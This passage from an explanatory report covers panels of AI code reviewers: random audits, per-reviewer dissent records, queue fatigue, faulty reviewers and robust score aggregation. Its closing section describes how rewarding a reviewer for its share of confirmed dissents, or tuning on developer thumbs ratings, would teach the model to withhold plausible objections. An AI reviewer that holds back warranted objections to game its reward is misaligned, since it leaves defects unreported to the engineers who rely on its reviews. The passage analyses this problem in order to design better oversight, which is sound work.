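Small audits can be falsely reassuring. In the engineer's panel, 2.3% of unanimous passes are defective, so an audit of 100 would find two or three defects on average, but one audit in ten would find none. As a rule of thumb, if an audit of *m* items finds no defects, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / *m*, which is 3% for an audit of 100. If the five models shared the blind spot described earlier, the rate would be about 4%, and the team would need to audit several hundred passes to reliably distinguish that from 2.3%.

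Random selection matters because items that someone already suspects are a poor guide to the rest, as appeals courts' reversal rates show. The team can still audit some areas more heavily if it chooses at random within each area. For example, it might audit a fifth of the passes on login code and a fiftieth of those on documentation, then count each login defect as 5 and each documentation defect as 50 when it estimates the total.

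The audit should use evidence the panel lacked, such as new tests or the judgment of an engineer who knows the system. Mixing audited and escalated items in one queue without labels also helps, because the person checking then won't expect every audited item to be sound.

### Recording each reviewer's dissents

For every dissent, the team should record the reason, the kind of defect alleged, whether the dissent was confirmed, refuted or left unresolved, and what settled it. The team can use these records to estimate separate rates for each reviewer, which the formula for unequal reviewers requires.

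Short records are unreliable. If 3 of a reviewer's 10 lone flags are right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. One remedy is to start each reviewer's estimate at the panel's average and adjust it gradually as the record grows. If 16% of all lone flags are right, and the team gives that average the weight of 20 past flags, the estimate for this reviewer is (3.2 + 3) / (20 + 10), or about 21%. After 100 flags, the reviewer's own record would count for much more than the panel's average.

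A model update can make an old record misleading, so the team should note the version, the prompt and the effort setting. It should also track the defects each reviewer missed, which it can discover only through audits, failures in use and objections by other reviewers.

### When the queue grows

Dissents are less informative when false alarms are common, a danger that also appears in the whistleblower model of appeals courts. If the false-alarm rate in the engineer's panel rose from 4% to 8%, the number of items with at least one flag would rise from 2,280 to about 3,725 per 10,000. The queue would still contain 572 defects, so the yield (the share of escalated items with a real defect) would fall from 25% to 15%.

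A longer queue may also tire the people who work through it. Suppose, for illustration, that they find 90% of the defects when they have 2,280 items to check but only 60% when they have 3,725. They would find 515 defects in the shorter queue and 343 in the longer one, so the extra flags would make the product less safe. The closest evidence from deployed systems is Anthropic's advice to limit minor comments, for example to five per review, and to stop raising new ones after the first round. Anthropic says this keeps reviews useful but gives no measurement of fatigue.

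When people can't carefully check every escalated item, the team should rank the items by expected loss (p × L) and start at the top. A 5% chance of exposing customer accounts may belong above a 60% chance of a spelling mistake. The team can then raise the threshold until the queue fits the time available. It should keep some time for audits, or nobody will know what the higher threshold misses.

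### Faulty reviewers

One broken reviewer can fill the queue. Jain and colleagues found that 9.7% of verdicts were missing. If verdicts went missing independently at that rate, and a system of five reviewers counted each missing verdict as a flag, about 40% of items would receive at least one false flag from this cause alone. Counting a missing verdict as a pass would hide the failure. The system should record the verdict as missing and run the reviewer again.

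If Anthropic's deployed service crashes or times out, it marks the check as neutral and does not block the change, so an engineer who looks only for objections could mistake the crash for a clean review.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels that average numerical scores. If two reviewers each give a summary 4 out of 5 and a third reviewer's unreadable reply is recorded as 0, the average is 2.7, but the median is still 4. When each reviewer scores several qualities at once, the paper uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reviewers' sets of scores. This method can detect a combination of scores that looks odd as a whole even when each score is plausible alone. It tolerates faults in fewer than half of the reviewers, or one in a panel of three.

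Such faults are common enough to matter. Across 13 models, an average of 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the smallest model failed on 33% of items in a multilingual test. When Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, the geometric median's typical error on one dataset was 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the average. With no faults added, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the average.

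The proof that one faulty judge can shift an average without limit applies only when scores are unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 5, one judge among three can move the average by at most 1.7 points. The largest gains in the experiments, up to 540-fold, came from scores far outside the permitted range, which a range check would have rejected.

A robust average, such as the geometric median, also can't distinguish a broken reviewer from a correct lone dissenter, since both are far from the rest of the panel. It steadies the overall score by discounting the votes that an escalation rule needs. A team can use the geometric median for the score and still keep the individual votes to decide what to escalate.

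An engineer can easily catch a reviewer's breakdown by watching its flag rate. At the earlier rates, a reviewer flags about 5.6% of items. Five or more flags in 20 items would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the engineer should check the reviewer before working through its objections. The engineer should also check after a sudden fall in the flag rate, but a fall takes longer to notice because flags are already rare.

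### Rewards that discourage dissent

Suppose a team uses its records to choose or train reviewers, and favours those with the highest share of their dissents confirmed. A reviewer has three possible objections, with a 90%, 40% and 15% chance of being right. It can expect 90% of its dissents to be confirmed if it raises only the first, but 48% if it raises all three. Training on this measure would teach the model to withhold the two less likely objections, although the cost rule might justify checking both.

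The team can avoid this by scoring dissents according to their consequences. A confirmed dissent earns L − C, the loss it prevents minus the cost of the review, and a refuted one loses C. Dissenting then raises the reviewer's expected score exactly when p × L is greater than C, which is the original cost rule. If a missed defect costs as much as 10 reviews, a confirmed dissent earns 9 points and a refuted one loses 1, so the reviewer gains on average by reporting any dissent with more than a 10% chance of being right.

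Developer ratings are an incomplete source for such scores. Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each of its reviewer's comments and uses the totals to tune the reviewer. Developers can rate a comment as wrong or noisy, but they have no button for reporting a defect the reviewer missed. Tuning on these ratings alone could therefore reward the reviewer for holding back comments. Random audits can find some of the missed defects, and the team can count each one against every reviewer that passed the item.
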